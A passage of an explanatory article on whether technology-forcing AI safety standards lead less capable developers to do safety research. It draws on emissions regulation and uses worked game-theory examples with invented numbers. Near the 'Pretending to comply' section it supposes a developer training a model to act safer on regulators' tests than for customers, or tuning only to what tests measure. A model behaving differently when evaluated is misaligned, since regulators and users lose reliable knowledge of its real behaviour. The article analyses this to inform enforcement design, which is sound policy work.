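# Technology-forcing safety standards and whether they induce safety research by less capable developers

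## What is a technology-forcing safety standard, and who counts as a less capable developer?

A technology-forcing standard is a legal requirement set beyond what current practice achieves, so that firms have to develop ways to meet it. The usual example is the Clean Air Act Amendments of 1970 (U.S. Congress, *Public Law 91-604*). The law required new cars to emit at least 90 per cent less carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons than the 1970 rules allowed, starting with model year 1975, and to make a similar cut in nitrogen oxides starting with model year 1976. It was not clear in 1970 how carmakers would do this, and Congress let them choose which device to use.

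An artificial intelligence (AI) safety standard would be technology-forcing in the same sense if developers could not yet meet it, or could meet it only at a cost they would not accept, and so had to do research before they could comply. The question is whether they would do that research, and whether all of them would or only those who find safety research easy. Most of the relevant theory comes from environmental economics, where the firm is a carmaker or a power company and "safety" means a lower rate of emissions. Some of that theory applies to AI, but probably not all of it.

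The National Research Council's *State and Federal Standards for Mobile-Source Emissions* (2006) has a narrower definition, which also requires that the regulator leave the technology unspecified and that an experiment or pilot has already shown that a suitable technology can work. Senator Edmund Muskie, the chief sponsor of the 1970 law, would not have accepted the second condition. He wanted a law not limited by what "is or appears to be technologically or economically feasible". The wider definition covers such a law too. The difference matters for AI because turning a laboratory method into a product is mostly engineering, and legislators can roughly estimate when that will be finished, whereas it is much harder to estimate when a discovery will be made.

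### Forcing technology, and what it is not

The opposite of a technology-forcing standard is a rule that requires only what firms already do. Los Angeles came close to this in the 1950s, when Kenneth Hahn, a county supervisor, wanted to require emissions-control devices on cars sold in the county. The county's lawyers told him that any such requirement would be void until "a satisfactory device is perfected and available on the market". Under that doctrine, a regulator can require wider use of an existing device but can't force firms to develop a new one. A comparable AI law would require each developer to publish the safety tests it already runs before a release. Such a law might do some good, since it would make the tests harder to drop later, but developers could comply without learning anything new.

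A regulator can also require everyone to match the best practice already in use. For toxic air pollution from existing industrial plants, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) must set standards at least as strict as what the top-performing 12 per cent of similar sources already achieve. The 1970 amendments contained a similar rule. Alongside the 90 per cent cut for cars, the Congressional Research Service (2020) lists a programme requiring the best available control technology at major new sources of pollution.

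The closest thing AI has to a technology-forcing standard is the safety and security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Developers of the most advanced models can sign it to help show that they meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. Signatories recognise that appropriate measures will often require them to adopt "at least the state of the art", unless they can conclusively rule out the risk with something less advanced.

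The Code is not purely a best-practice rule, though. Its signatories also recognise that the chapter should encourage them to *advance* the state of the art, not just adopt it. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, judges that the chapter sets a minimum "far beyond current industry practices". A rule can match the best practice in an industry and still be far above the usual one. Under the toxics rule, for example, a plant among the cleanest 12 per cent may have nothing to do, while a dirtier plant has to install equipment it has never run. To keep the terms distinct, it helps to call a standard technology-forcing only if no firm in the industry yet meets it at acceptable cost. If even one firm does, the standard is a best-practice rule, even if the least advanced firms experience it as much like forcing.

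Suppose that skilled attackers can get instructions for making a dangerous pathogen out of every advanced AI model on sale. A legislature could then pass a technology-forcing rule that, starting in two years, bars the release of any new model unless an independent team has tried for a month to extract such instructions and failed. No developer could comply by copying another, because every existing model is vulnerable.

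That imaginary law is a performance standard because it fixes the result and leaves the method to the firm. A technique mandate names the method, for instance by requiring every developer to run a second model that screens the answers of the first. The 1970 car limits forced technology through a performance standard, but a regulator can also force technology by naming one that experts expect to work and that nobody has finished developing, as Lee, Hounshell and Veloso (2007) point out in *Innovation and Technology Policy*. Some rules are hard to classify. The US rule of 1970 on protecting car occupants specified a result, by limiting the injuries to a dummy in a frontal crash at up to 30 miles per hour, but the Secretary of Transportation had already made clear in public that he meant airbags.

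### Two meanings of capability

A *less capable developer* is one that needs more research to reach a given level of safety. This follows the economic models, in which a capable firm can reach a given level of safety, or of cleanliness, with little research. The models define capability this way because the amount of research a firm needs determines how it responds to a safety standard. In ordinary talk about AI, a capable developer is one whose models can do a lot, such as write software, find security holes, or plan an experiment. The less capable developer in the economic sense need not be the one with the weaker AI model.

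The two kinds of capability probably go together much of the time, since the money and staff that produce a powerful model can also support a good safety team. But a developer with a more powerful model may not be better able to meet a safety standard. Its model may be harder to make safe because it has more dangerous abilities to guard, and a developer at the frontier meets each problem before anyone has published a solution, whereas a developer a year behind may be able to use a published one. If the standard concerns actual harm, a weak model might pass with no safety work at all, because it cannot do what the regulator fears. Even developers with equally powerful models may differ. If one of them lets anyone download its model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system), it cannot patch or withdraw the copies afterwards, so the same level of safety may well cost it more.

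Company size is a separate criterion. The Code allows simplified compliance by small and medium-sized firms, which makes sense as relief from paperwork but does not sort developers by what safety costs them. A regulator can look up a firm's headcount or test how powerful its model is far more easily than it can find out what the next increment of safety would cost.

How much a firm invests early to meet a standard depends on its costs. Kleit (1988), in *Enforcing Time Inconsistent Government Regulations*, modelled a firm under rules like those for car emissions and fuel economy. The firm has to reach a standard S. It can cover part of the distance, F, by investing early, at a cost of aF², and it must cover the rest, H = S − F, by changing its products late, at a cost of bH². Late changes generally cost more, so b is generally larger than a. If the firm is sure the government will enforce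 S, its cheapest plan is F = bS/(a + b).

Kleit's model has a single firm, whose costs the government knows. We can apply the same formulas to two firms that both have b = 3 and face S = 4. One has a = 1, and the other has a = 3, so early research is no cheaper for the second firm than late changes.

| | Progress from early research (F) | Spending on that research | Progress from late changes (H) | Total cost |
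|---|---|---|---|---|
| More capable firm (a = 1) | 3 | 9 | 1 | 12 |
| Less capable firm (a = 3) | 2 | 12 | 2 | 24 |

The less capable firm spends more on research than its rival but makes less progress, and it relies more on late changes. Whether it "does more research" therefore depends on whether we measure research by spending or by progress.

In the fuel-economy case, late changes meant restricting the mix of cars on sale. For an AI developer, they might mean blocking every question about biology, including harmless ones. The Code's signatories acknowledge that stopping misuse without blocking legitimate biomedical work takes more technical effort and innovation than using blunter methods.

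### What the regulator knows, and what it can promise

The table shows which firm has the higher costs, but a regulator usually doesn't have that information. A developer's *private information* is what it knows about its own capability and costs that the regulator does not. When a developer says it cannot meet a standard by the deadline, it may be telling the truth or hoping for a weaker standard, and the regulator can't tell which from the claim alone.

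Congress partly provided for this in 1970 by telling the EPA to arrange for the National Academy of Sciences to study whether the car limits were technologically feasible and report twice a year. It also let the EPA use its legal powers to make firms run tests and hand over records for the study. A regulator can also try to infer costs from what firms do. Economists call it *pooling* when developers of different capability behave alike, so that the regulator learns nothing from their behaviour, and *separating* when their behaviour reveals which is which.

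A developer that makes rapid progress may keep quiet about it for fear that the regulator will demand more next time. Holding back for this reason is called the *ratchet effect*. But the developer may also want to publicize its progress if a stricter rule would hurt its competitors more than itself. This motive is called *raising rivals' costs*.

The ratchet effect depends on the regulator being unable to promise that it will leave the standard alone. *Commitment* is the regulator's ability to bind itself in advance to a standard it may later want to loosen or tighten. Kleit, whose paper is about loosening, notes that a government cannot legally bind its own future actions. If firms have invested nothing by the deadline, enforcing the standard would be very expensive for them, and perhaps for society in general, so the government has good reason to relent. Firms can predict this, so they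 never invest.

Kleit calls this conclusion logical but apparently untrue, since American carmakers complained loudly and won some delay but eventually installed pollution controls. He explains that firms cannot be sure the government will be able to relent, because the agency in charge prefers to enforce and the president may be too weak or too busy to overrule it.

The 1970 law also partly committed the EPA to the car limits. A manufacturer could ask the agency to suspend them, but only for one year, and the agency could agree only if it found, among other things, that the manufacturer had made all good-faith efforts and that effective technology was not available. During a suspension, a best-practice rule replaced the technology-forcing standard, and the manufacturer had to meet an interim limit set at the greatest degree of control achievable with available technology.

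### New research, or the cost of catching up

When a less capable developer responds to a strict standard by spending more on safety, the extra money may go towards new safety research or only towards compliance. *New safety research* produces knowledge that no developer had before. *Compliance spending* is whatever else a developer pays to meet the rule, including licences, tests, reports, lost sales from blocked features, and the work of reproducing methods that others already have. Reproducing methods can look exactly like research in a company's accounts, and it may occupy good scientists for months, particularly if the leading developer keeps its methods secret. It also makes the developer's models safer, which matters, but it adds nothing to what the best-informed developer already knew.

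The car limits let a firm either develop a new device or license one, as Johnson (2016) observes in *Environmental regulation and technological development in the U.S. auto industry*. Economists disagree about which response to expect from polluting firms in general. ITIF's literature review, *When Does Environmental Regulation Stimulate Technological Innovation?*, describes two camps. One holds that regulated firms stick to well-established methods to avoid uncertainty, even when those methods are costly, and that the spending may crowd out innovation. The other holds that the need to comply pushes firms to explore neglected approaches. The review concludes that neither camp is always right.

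Telling the two apart requires a measure. Lee, Veloso and Hounshell (2007), in *Linking Induced Technological Change, Competitiveness and Environmental Regulation*, counted patent applications in car emissions control. A patent must claim something new, so the count leaves out firms that only buy a licence, but it also misses new know-how that nobody patents. AI safety seems to have no equally convenient count, since much of the work appears in papers and shared code or stays inside the company.

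The border isn't sharp. A developer that can't afford the leader's method might find a cheaper one that protects just as well, and the Code's signatories accept that this would count as advancing the state of the art. It seems right to call it new research, whoever does it. But other firms can use part of a firm's research without paying for it, and the more of this *spillover* there is, the less a trailing developer has to discover for itself.

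Suppose a developer has high research costs that the regulator cannot observe. Under Kleit's formulas with certain enforcement, its safety research keeps rising as the standard rises, because F grows in proportion to S. But this result depends on the firm having no choice but to comply. If both firms can leave the market, and do so when complying costs more than the market is worth to them, say 54 in the units of the table, the less capable firm leaves and stops its research once S passes 6, while its rival continues until S is about 8.5. These numbers are made up, and a real AI developer's breaking point would have to be found empirically. Even below that point, it is an open question whether the less capable developer's research produces new knowledge or only helps it catch up with what others already know.

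## Why would a standard above current practice produce research, and from whom?

The usual explanation of why a strict rule would lead firms to do research began as a theory about wages. In *Distribution and Economic Progress*, a chapter of his *Theory of Wages*, Hicks (1932) asked why so many inventions save labour and so few save capital. He answered that a change in relative prices is "a spur to invention". When labour becomes expensive compared with machines, firms look for ways to use less of it. He called the resulting inventions "induced" and all others "autonomous".

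The same reasoning applies to safety if a rule makes unsafe products costly to sell. Suppose a developer could stop its model from giving out dangerous instructions for $10 million a year, and a research project would cut this to $4 million. Without a rule, a developer that doesn't stop the instructions would save nothing from the project. If the law bars it from selling a model that gives such instructions, the project saves it $6 million a year.

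A developer that meets a legal limit gains nothing by going past it, unless it expects the regulator to tighten the limit later or its customers to pay for the extra safety. If it instead had to pay for every unit of harm, it would always gain by reducing harm further.

Hicks also thought that firms would respond in ways other than research. They might make more of the products that need little of the expensive input, or they might adopt existing methods that weren't profitable before. He suggested that the most important example of the second response might be the spread of methods from firms that already use them to firms that previously couldn't afford them. For a less capable AI developer, the equivalents would be dropping risky features and copying the leader's safety methods. So the induced-innovation argument is a reason to expect some research after a strict rule, but not from every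 firm.

### The Porter hypothesis and its critics

Hicks allowed that a change in prices might also lead firms to methods that would have been profitable before the change, had anyone known of them. He thought such inventions were "perhaps not very common". Michael Porter, who studies competition between firms at Harvard Business School, thinks they are common where pollution is concerned. Porter and van der Linde (1995), in *Toward a New Conception of the Environment-Competitiveness Relationship*, argued that a well-designed strict standard can trigger innovations that offset some or all of the cost of complying, and in the best case leave the firm better off than it would have been without the rule. Economists call this the Porter hypothesis.

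Porter and van der Linde argue that firms miss changes that would pay for themselves, because managers have limited attention and incomplete information. They say this in reply to the objection that a profit-seeking firm would already have made any such change. Their best evidence is the EPA's Green Lights programme, in which firms volunteered to review their electricity use and got advice in return. Nearly 80 per cent of the lighting upgrades that the firms reported paid for themselves within two years, yet the firms had not made them before they joined.

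Green Lights was voluntary and mostly spread existing technology. The case of Raytheon, an electronics company, is closer to technology-forcing. Raytheon cleaned its circuit boards with chlorofluorocarbons, and the Montreal Protocol and the US Clean Air Act required it to stop because these chemicals destroy ozone. Its scientists at first thought it impossible to eliminate them entirely. They eventually adopted a different, reusable cleaning agent, and the boards' average quality rose and operating costs fell.

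Porter and van der Linde also claim that a strict rule can produce more innovation than a lax one. A firm can meet a lax rule with small adjustments, such as treating its waste before releasing it, but a strict rule may force it to redesign the product or the process. As the rule gets stricter, the savings from a redesign may grow faster than the cost of compliance, which would reduce the net cost.

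Palmer, Oates and Portney (1995), in *Tightening Environmental Standards*, replied that such offsets are special cases and that, in the data, they are minuscule compared with what firms spend on controlling pollution. By their figures, reported in the Wilson Quarterly's *Do Green Regulations Pay?*, Americans spent $102 billion on pollution abatement and control in 1992, and the estimated offsets were less than $2 billion, or under 2 per cent. They concluded that the benefits of a cleaner environment have to justify a rule's cost, since no one can assume the rule will be free. They were not arguing against environmental rules in general.

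Ng reports in *Deriving Competitive Advantage from Environmental Regulations* that critics also object that the offsets are worth less than what else the firm could have done with the same money and management effort.

Porter and van der Linde rightly point out that cost figures often leave out the benefits of innovation. Forecasts can be even less accurate. In one study of the pulp and paper industry, compliance cost $4.00 to $5.50 a ton, when the industry had predicted $16.40. The industry may have exaggerated its forecast to fight the rule, but some of the gap probably came from firms finding cheaper methods once they had to look. The cost was still well above zero, so this kind of evidence supports the claim that strict rules induce innovation much better than the claim that the innovation pays for itself.

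A different problem with their broadest survey is that it covers only changes that plants chose to make. INFORM, an environmental research organization, studied 181 changes that 29 chemical plants had made to produce less waste, and found that only one had raised net costs. But the plants presumably avoided many other changes that looked likely to lose money. They also cited the cost of waste disposal as a motive more often than regulation. The survey shows that profitable changes were available, but not how the plants would have responded to a rule that demanded much more.

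The argument has since split into several claims. In *Designing Innovation-Friendly Regulation*, Meyers and de Streel (2026) distinguish a narrow version, in which regulation only steers innovation in certain directions, a weak version, in which it triggers innovation that would not otherwise happen, and a strong version, in which it raises the firm's overall productivity. They find reasonable evidence for the narrow and weak versions but consider the strong version more controversial. They wrote the paper for CERRE, a Brussels think tank, in a project that Amazon, Microsoft and several national regulators supported. IZA World of Labor's *Environmental regulations and business decisions* is less favourable to the strong version, reporting that productivity tends to fall at regulated firms, although the costs of regulation are usually a small share of a firm's total costs.

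The weak version is enough to show that a safety standard produces safety research. A developer might lose money on all the research it does to comply, and still do it because otherwise it couldn't sell its model. The strong version matters because offsets would help a struggling developer stay in the market.

It's not clear that AI developers should expect large offsets. Porter and van der Linde argue that pollution is usually a sign of waste, since it contains material that the firm paid for and didn't use. The harm that an AI model does to strangers isn't wasted input. Safety and quality overlap somewhat, because a model that reliably follows its instructions is both safer and more useful, but blocking a rare catastrophic misuse might do nothing for ordinary customers. Meyers and de Streel find very little literature on whether the Porter hypothesis applies to digital regulation, and they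 suspect that digital rules are more likely than environmental ones to impose net costs.

Even on Porter and van der Linde's account, the research may come mostly from firms that were already good at it. They observe that internationally competitive industries seem much better able to innovate in response to regulation than industries that were uncompetitive to begin with. They suggest that uncompetitive industries may treat their waste instead, at a cost that is easy to measure. But they say that no study of regulation and competitiveness had accounted for this initial difference, and they were comparing industries, not firms within an industry.

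### A worked example with two developers

To see how two developers in the same industry could respond differently, suppose current practice is safety level 0, and reaching level *s* takes research costing *cs*²/2. A capable developer has *c* = 1, and a less capable one has *c* = 2, so it needs twice as much research to reach any level. Deploying the model earns either developer 9 before research costs. Each developer either does the research and deploys, or does neither. Unlike the firm in Kleit's model, neither developer can fall back on late changes to the product.

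| Standard | Capable developer's research | Capable developer's profit | Less capable developer's research | Less capable developer's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 7 | 4 | 5 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 9 | 0 |
| 4 | 8 | 1 | 0 (gives up) | 0 |

At *s* = 2, the less capable developer spends 4 on research, twice as much as its rival. At *s* = 3, it spends all 9 that it earns from deployment, so it breaks even, and we assume it still complies. At *s* = 4, complying would cost it 16, more than the 9 it earns, so it gives up and spends nothing on research. The more capable developer still complies and spends 8.

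A developer gives up when *cs*²/2 is more than 9, which means the standard is above √(18/*c*). That threshold is 3 for the less capable developer and about 4.2 for the capable one. Each spends 9 just before it gives up, but the capable developer meets a higher standard for the same money. In general, a rule of this kind can't get a developer, however capable, to spend more on research than it earns from deployment.

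So capability alone doesn't decide who gives up first. If deployment were worth 18 to the less capable developer, perhaps because it had more customers, that developer would also hold out until about 4.2. A developer that is bad at safety research but has a very large market could outlast a more capable developer with a small one.

Offsets like those Porter and van der Linde describe would help in the same way. If the research needed for level 4 also improved the product enough to bring in another 7, the less capable developer would earn 16, spend 16, and stay. The offset would cover less than half of its research costs, and the developer would still be worse off than without the rule. If offsets grew fast enough with the standard, research would not drop suddenly, but the example has no offsets and its costs rise faster with each level.

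If there is one developer of each kind, their total research spending is 6 at the lowest standard, 13.5 at the middle one (level 3) and 8 at the highest (level 4). A regulator that only wanted to maximize research spending would therefore choose level 3. But if both developers arrive at the same method there, the less capable developer's 9, two-thirds of the total, has only gone into catching up. At level 4, the capable developer spends 8 and gets further than either developer does at level 3.

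Meyers and de Streel reach a similar view of strictness from the literature. A rule that is too weak may add compliance costs without changing what firms do, while one that is too strict can deter investment or drive firms out of the market. They add that firms need a credible path to an alternative technology. In the example, the less capable developer can see a path to level 4, but following it would cost more than the market is worth to that developer.

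### Which standard should the regulator choose?

The regulator cares about more than research, and it doesn't know which kind of developer it is dealing with. Suppose deployment is worth 15 to society before counting any harm, with 9 going to the developer and 6 to its users. The harm is 16 − 4*s*, so it falls from 16 at current practice to 0 at level 4. Without a standard, the developer does no safety research, and society gets 15 − 16 = −1, which is slightly worse than not having the model at all.

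If a developer complies with a standard of *s*, society gets

15 − (16 − 4*s*) − *cs*²/2 = 4*s* − 1 − *cs*²/2.

If the developer gives up, society gets 0.

| Standard | Value to society if the developer is capable | Value to society if it is less capable |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 − 1 − 2 = 5 | 8 − 1 − 4 = 3 |
| 3 | 12 − 1 − 4.5 = 6.5 | 12 − 1 − 9 = 2 |
| 4 | 16 − 1 − 8 = 7 | 0 (gives up) |

A regulator that knew the developer was capable would choose 4, and one that knew it was less capable would choose 2. Suppose that it only knows the probability *p* that the developer is capable. The expected values are then:

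- 5*p* + 3(1 − *p*) = 3 + 2*p* for a standard of 2
- 6.5*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + 4.5*p* for a standard of 3
- 7*p* for a standard of 4

A standard of 3 is better than 2 when 2 + 4.5*p* is more than 3 + 2*p*, which happens when *p* is above 0.4. A standard of 4 is better than 3 when 7*p* is more than 2 + 4.5*p*, which happens when *p* is above 0.8. So the regulator should choose 2 if *p* is below 0.4, 3 if it is between 0.4 and 0.8, and 4 if it is above 0.8.

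In the middle range, the regulator induces the maximum research from a less capable developer, though that is not its aim. Level 2 would be better for that developer and for society, but the regulator can't be sure which type of developer it faces. It sets level 3 because the developer may well be capable, in which case the extra safety is worth having. Above 0.8, the regulator knowingly sets a standard that a less capable developer will not meet, because it thinks the developer is unlikely to be less capable.

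Asking the developer how capable it is wouldn't help much. A capable developer makes a profit of 7 under a standard of 2 and only 1 under a standard of 4, so it would gain 6 by persuading the regulator that it was less capable. At *p* = 0.5, the best single standard is 3, with an expected value to society of 4.25. If the regulator could tell capable developers from less capable ones, that value would be 7 half the time and 3 half the time, or 5 on average, so the regulator's ignorance lowers it by 0.75.

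These thresholds depend on the made-up numbers, and *p* would be hard to estimate for real AI developers. With different numbers, the best standard would probably still depend on how common less capable developers are, and a regulator could probably still reasonably choose a standard that some of them can't meet.

### Pretending to comply

So far the developers have either complied or given up, but they might also pretend to comply. In the example, a less capable developer has to spend 9 on research to meet a standard of 3. If it instead deploys an unsafe model and claims that the model is safe, it saves the 9 but risks a penalty. It will cheat if the expected penalty (the chance that the regulator catches it multiplied by everything it would then lose) is below 9. If the chance is one in ten, the loss has to be at least 90 to deter it, which is ten times what the model earns.

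The capable developer would save only 4.5 by cheating at the same standard. If the expected penalty is between 4.5 and 9, the capable developer does the research and the less capable one cheats. At level 4, the less capable developer would otherwise leave and earn nothing, so cheating is better for it if the expected penalty is less than 9.

Weak enforcement is therefore a reason for a lower standard. Suppose the expected penalty is 5. At level 2, both developers comply, because research costs them only 2 and 4. At level 3, the less capable one cheats, and society gets −1 from it instead of 2 (fines only move money around, so they don't count). At level 4, both cheat. The regulator should now move from level 2 to level 3 only if *p* is above about 0.73, compared with 0.4 before, and it should never choose level 4.

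*Regulatory Compliance in the Automobile Industry* (Guo, Parlane and Ryan, 2025) models two carmakers that face a new emissions standard and decide how much to invest in research. The research may fail, but it is more likely to succeed if a firm invests more or has a greater capability to innovate. A firm whose research fails can still comply, at a higher cost. Once both firms know how their research turned out, they decide whether to switch on a "defeat device", which makes a car look compliant during the regulator's tests. If the regulator detects the device, the firm must pay a penalty and still comply.

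A made-up example shows how cheating affects research in the simplest version of this model, where success saves the firm a fixed sum. Suppose complying costs 2 after successful research and 8 after failed research, and the regulator detects half of all cheating. A firm whose research failed can expect to avoid half of the 8 by cheating, so it will cheat if the expected penalty is below 4. A firm whose research succeeded will cheat only if the expected penalty is below 1.

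Before it invests in research, the firm considers whether it will cheat. If the expected penalty is so low that it will cheat whether or not its research succeeds, success saves it 6 only when the regulator catches it, which happens half the time, so success is worth 3. If the expected penalty is high enough that it will never cheat, success is worth the full 6. A firm that plans to cheat therefore has less reason to do research, which is why Guo and colleagues call cheating and research strategic substitutes. A less capable firm's research is more likely to fail, so the firm is also more likely to cheat.

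In the model, stronger enforcement usually leads to more research, but it can lead to less when failed research also makes each car more expensive to produce. One firm's gain from cheating then depends on whether the other cheats too. For a certain range of expected penalties, two firms that have both failed will each cheat some of the time. If the penalty rises slightly within this range, they cheat less often, and each firm's profit after a double failure rises because its rival is less likely to have a cost advantage from cheating. Failure then reduces profit by less, so both firms invest less in avoiding it. Above this range, neither firm cheats, and a higher penalty makes no difference.

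Competition has a mixed effect too. Outside that range, as cars become closer substitutes, firms that are more likely than not to succeed at research do less of it, and firms that are likely to fail do more. Guo and colleagues compare two equally weak firms with two equally strong ones, so their results don't show what a less capable developer does when its rival is strong.

Guo and colleagues built their model around the Volkswagen scandal. In 2015 the EPA accused Volkswagen of putting defeat devices in about 480,000 diesel cars, and the company later faced more than $30 billion in fines in the United States. It had bought an emissions-control system from Mercedes-Benz but rejected it as inconvenient and expensive, then chose a cheaper technology that cut fuel efficiency when it was working properly. Guo and colleagues speculate that Volkswagen may not have been a particularly capable innovator.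 That would fit the model, but they also cite an account in which the company left the device in place even after it had developed a successful technology, so failed research can't be the whole explanation.

An AI developer could similarly train a model to behave more safely on the regulator's test than it does for customers. With less intent to deceive, it could also work only on what the test measures until the score is good enough. In either case, the developer might employ many safety researchers without making its models much safer. To distinguish this from real compliance, the regulator would need tests the developer can't predict or a way to check how the model behaves in use.

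### Uncertain research, spillovers and finance

The worked example assumes that research always succeeds. If it might fail, a developer will give up at a lower standard. With an even chance of failure, and no deployment if the research fails, a developer can expect to earn only 4.5, so it will spend at most that much. The less capable developer then gives up just above level 2 instead of level 3, and the capable one gives up above level 3. The risk of failure matters more for AI than for most pollution rules if nobody has yet shown that a given level of safety is possible.

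Research can also turn out better than expected. *Environmental Policy, R&D and the Porter Hypothesis* (Innes 2006) describes a model by David Popp in which research sometimes more than repays the cost of the regulation, although the regulation still lowers profits on average. That would explain why Porter and van der Linde found so many successes while their critics found so little in the totals. Innes's own model, in which two firms sell competing products under a pollution standard and either may fail at research, gives a further reason for strictness. In most of his numerical examples, the regulator does best by promising tougher standards than it will want once it knows the research results, though firms may not believe the promise.

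The example also leaves out spillovers, which could keep the less capable developer in a market it would otherwise leave. But the capable developer then has less reason to go first, since it pays for results its competitors will share. Meyers and de Streel argue that private firms invest too little in innovation partly because the benefits often go to society at large or to "fast followers". A binding deadline limits how long everyone can wait for someone else to do the work, but a developer may still hope to copy a solution just before the deadline, or to get the deadline postponed if nobody has found one.

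Finally, the developers in the example can spend up to 9 on research before they have earned anything. Large companies can often fund this from profits on other products, but a small developer may need investors or a loan. Meyers and de Streel note that investors may want safer or quicker returns than risky research can offer, particularly in the EU, where businesses rely more on debt than on equity. If the less capable developer could raise only 6, it would have to give up if the standard were above about 2.4, even though complying with any standard below 3 would be profitable. A regulator could keep such a developer in the market by lowering the standard, but a loan would do so without reducing safety.

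## What happens when the regulator revises the standard after seeing what developers achieve?

So far the regulator has set one standard and left it alone. In practice it can change the standard once it sees how developers have done, and developers know this when they decide how much research to do. Economists study the problem as a game with two periods. For a single AI developer, it goes like this:

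1. The developer learns whether it is capable or less capable. The regulator knows only the probability *p* that it is capable.
2. The regulator announces a standard for the first period.
3. The developer chooses how much safety research to do. It can meet the standard, exceed it or stay out of the market.
4. The regulator observes the level of safety the developer reached, but not the level it could have reached, and updates its estimate of *p*.
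5. The regulator sets a standard for the second period, and the developer chooses again.

Yao (1988), in *Strategic responses to automobile emissions control*, applied game theory to technology-forcing rules for cars. In the model, a regulator that cannot commit to a standard in advance faces an industry whose members choose their research jointly, as if they were one firm. According to Puller (2006), in *The strategic use of innovation to influence regulatory standards*, Yao found that the industry has an incentive to invest too little if the regulator has incomplete information about its potential to innovate. Ossokina and Swank (2008), in *Adoption Subsidy versus Technology Standards under Asymmetric Information*, write that firms underinvest to limit the government's scope for strengthening the policy later. Earlier work had found this under pollution taxes and tradeable permits. They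 credit Yao, and a 1991 paper by Malik, with showing that it can also happen under direct regulation if the government can adjust how strict the rule is.

Puller's summary treats the industry as a whole and does not distinguish a capable industry from a less capable one. The motive to hold back probably belongs mainly to a capable industry, because a less capable one would want the regulator to know its true capability. But a less capable developer can still be worse off when a capable one hides what it can do.

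### The ratchet effect

*Innovation under the Threat of Stricter Environmental Standards* (Cadot and Sinclair-Desgagné, 1995) compares firms that hold back in this way to prisoners of war who work slowly from the start so that the camp authorities don't learn how much they can do.

Martin Weitzman's classic paper *The ratchet principle and performance incentives* (1980) assumes that the planner follows a fixed rule. A manager earns a bonus for output above a target, and the next target rises by some share of the excess. Suppose the share is a half and the manager discounts the future at 10 per cent a year. One extra unit this year earns a bonus of 1, but it raises next year's target by a half, the following year's by a quarter, and so on. The higher targets reduce later bonuses by an amount worth about 0.83 today, so the manager gains only about 0.17.

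In *Planning under incomplete information and the ratchet effect* (1985), Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole instead model a planner who learns about the firm from its output and cannot promise to ignore what it learns. Ambec and Coria report in *The informational value of environmental taxes* (2021) that in such models the ratchet effect often leads to pooling or partial pooling. They describe a model by Laffont and Tirole in which a buyer doesn't know a supplier's production costs. The best one-period contract gets every type of supplier to reveal its costs, but some pooling in the first period is unavoidable when the relationship is repeated.

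These models are about planning, procurement and pollution, but the same reasoning applies to an AI developer that expects a stricter rule after it does well. The state-of-the-art requirement in the EU's Code of Practice may resemble Weitzman's fixed rule, since it can rise whenever a developer improves on existing methods.

### What a capable developer gains by hiding

Suppose the one-period example has a second period, in which developers must pay the same research costs again because each new model needs new safety research. The regulator still chooses between levels 2, 3 and 4, and everyone gives both periods equal weight.

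Suppose the first standard is 2, which both kinds of developer can meet at a profit. If a developer reaches level 4, the regulator concludes that the developer is capable, because a less capable one couldn't afford to. The regulator then sets the second standard at 4, and the developer earns 1 in the second period. If a capable developer imitates a less capable one by stopping at level 2, the regulator learns nothing and has to rely on *p*.

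| Second period | *p* below 0.4 | *p* between 0.4 and 0.8 | *p* above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard if the regulator has learned nothing | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Capable developer's profit if it hid | 7 | 4.5 | 1 |
| Capable developer's profit if it revealed itself | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Gain from hiding | 6 | 3.5 | 0 |
| Less capable developer's profit | 5 | 0 | 0 (gives up) |

The ratchet effect matters when somebody would reward a capable developer for going beyond level 2, since it would otherwise stop there anyway. Suppose a customer offers an extra 8 for a model at level 4, in the first period only. The additional research costs 6, so a developer that ignored the future would accept and make a profit of 2. A developer that looks ahead will refuse if *p* is below 0.8, since accepting would lose it 6 or 3.5 in the second period. It therefore does 2 units of research instead of 8, and the customer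 does not get the safer model.

If *p* is above 0.8, capable developers hide only some of the time, which economists call partial pooling. If they always hid, they would gain nothing by it, because the regulator would set the standard at 4 anyway. If they always accepted the customer's offer, the regulator would assume that any developer that stopped at level 2 was less capable and would leave the standard at 2, so a capable developer could gain 6 by hiding. At *p* = 0.9, a capable developer hides with a probability of about 0.44. When the regulator sees a developer stop at level 2, it is then 80 per cent sure that the developer is capable, which makes it indifferent between setting the standard at 3 and setting it at 4.

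This hurts the less capable developer even though it has nothing to hide. In the middle range, a standard of 3 instead of 2 raises its research from 4 to 9 and cuts its profit from 5 to 0. So the ratchet effect can reduce the capable developer's research while increasing the less capable one's. Above 0.8, if nobody makes an offer like the customer's, the regulator raises the standard to 4 and the less capable developer gives up, unless it can prove its limits.

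A less capable developer would have trouble proving its limits to the regulator. It would pay up to 5 to do so, since it would then earn 5 instead of nothing, but a capable developer would pay up to 6 to convince the regulator that it has the same limits. The regulator therefore can't rely on evidence that costs both developers the same to produce. It needs evidence that a capable developer can't easily fake, such as records of failed experiments that inspectors collected while the work was going on.

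Outsiders also struggle to tell whether a firm is hiding what it can achieve. Puller mentions that supporters of electric-vehicle rules have accused carmakers of suppressing fuel-cell technology to discourage regulation. But progress would look just as slow if fuel cells were simply hard to develop.

An AI developer could hide its capability by leaving a working safety method out of its products, or by using the method without publishing it. If it doesn't publish, less capable developers also lose the spillover from its research. They may then face a standard based on an overestimate of their capability, with less help in meeting it.

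The example changes a lot if safety research lasts. Suppose a developer that has reached level 3 can stay there for free and pays only for the research needed to go higher. A less capable developer that spent 9 to reach level 3 in the first period can then reach level 4 for another 7. It earns 9 in each period, so it can afford this, though it could not have afforded 16 at once. Tightening the standard gradually would keep it in the market and lead it to do more research. A capable developer would still have a reason to hide what it can achieve, because going from level 3 to level 4 would cost it 3.5 that it could otherwise keep. In AI, safety research probably lasts only in part, since some methods carry over to the next model but new abilities create new problems.

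### Promising not to change the standard

If a low first standard encourages capable developers to hide their ability, the regulator might try starting with a strict one. Suppose it announces a standard of 4, but everyone knows it can change the standard later. A less capable developer stays out of the market. A capable developer can comply and earn 1 in each period, or it can stay out and claim that level 4 is impossible. If it stays out and *p* is below 0.4, the regulator will cut the standard to 2, and the capable developer will earn 7. If *p* is between 0.4 and 0.8, the regulator will cut it to 3, and the developer will earn 4.5. In both cases the developer earns more than the total of 2 it would get by complying, so nobody does any research in the first period.

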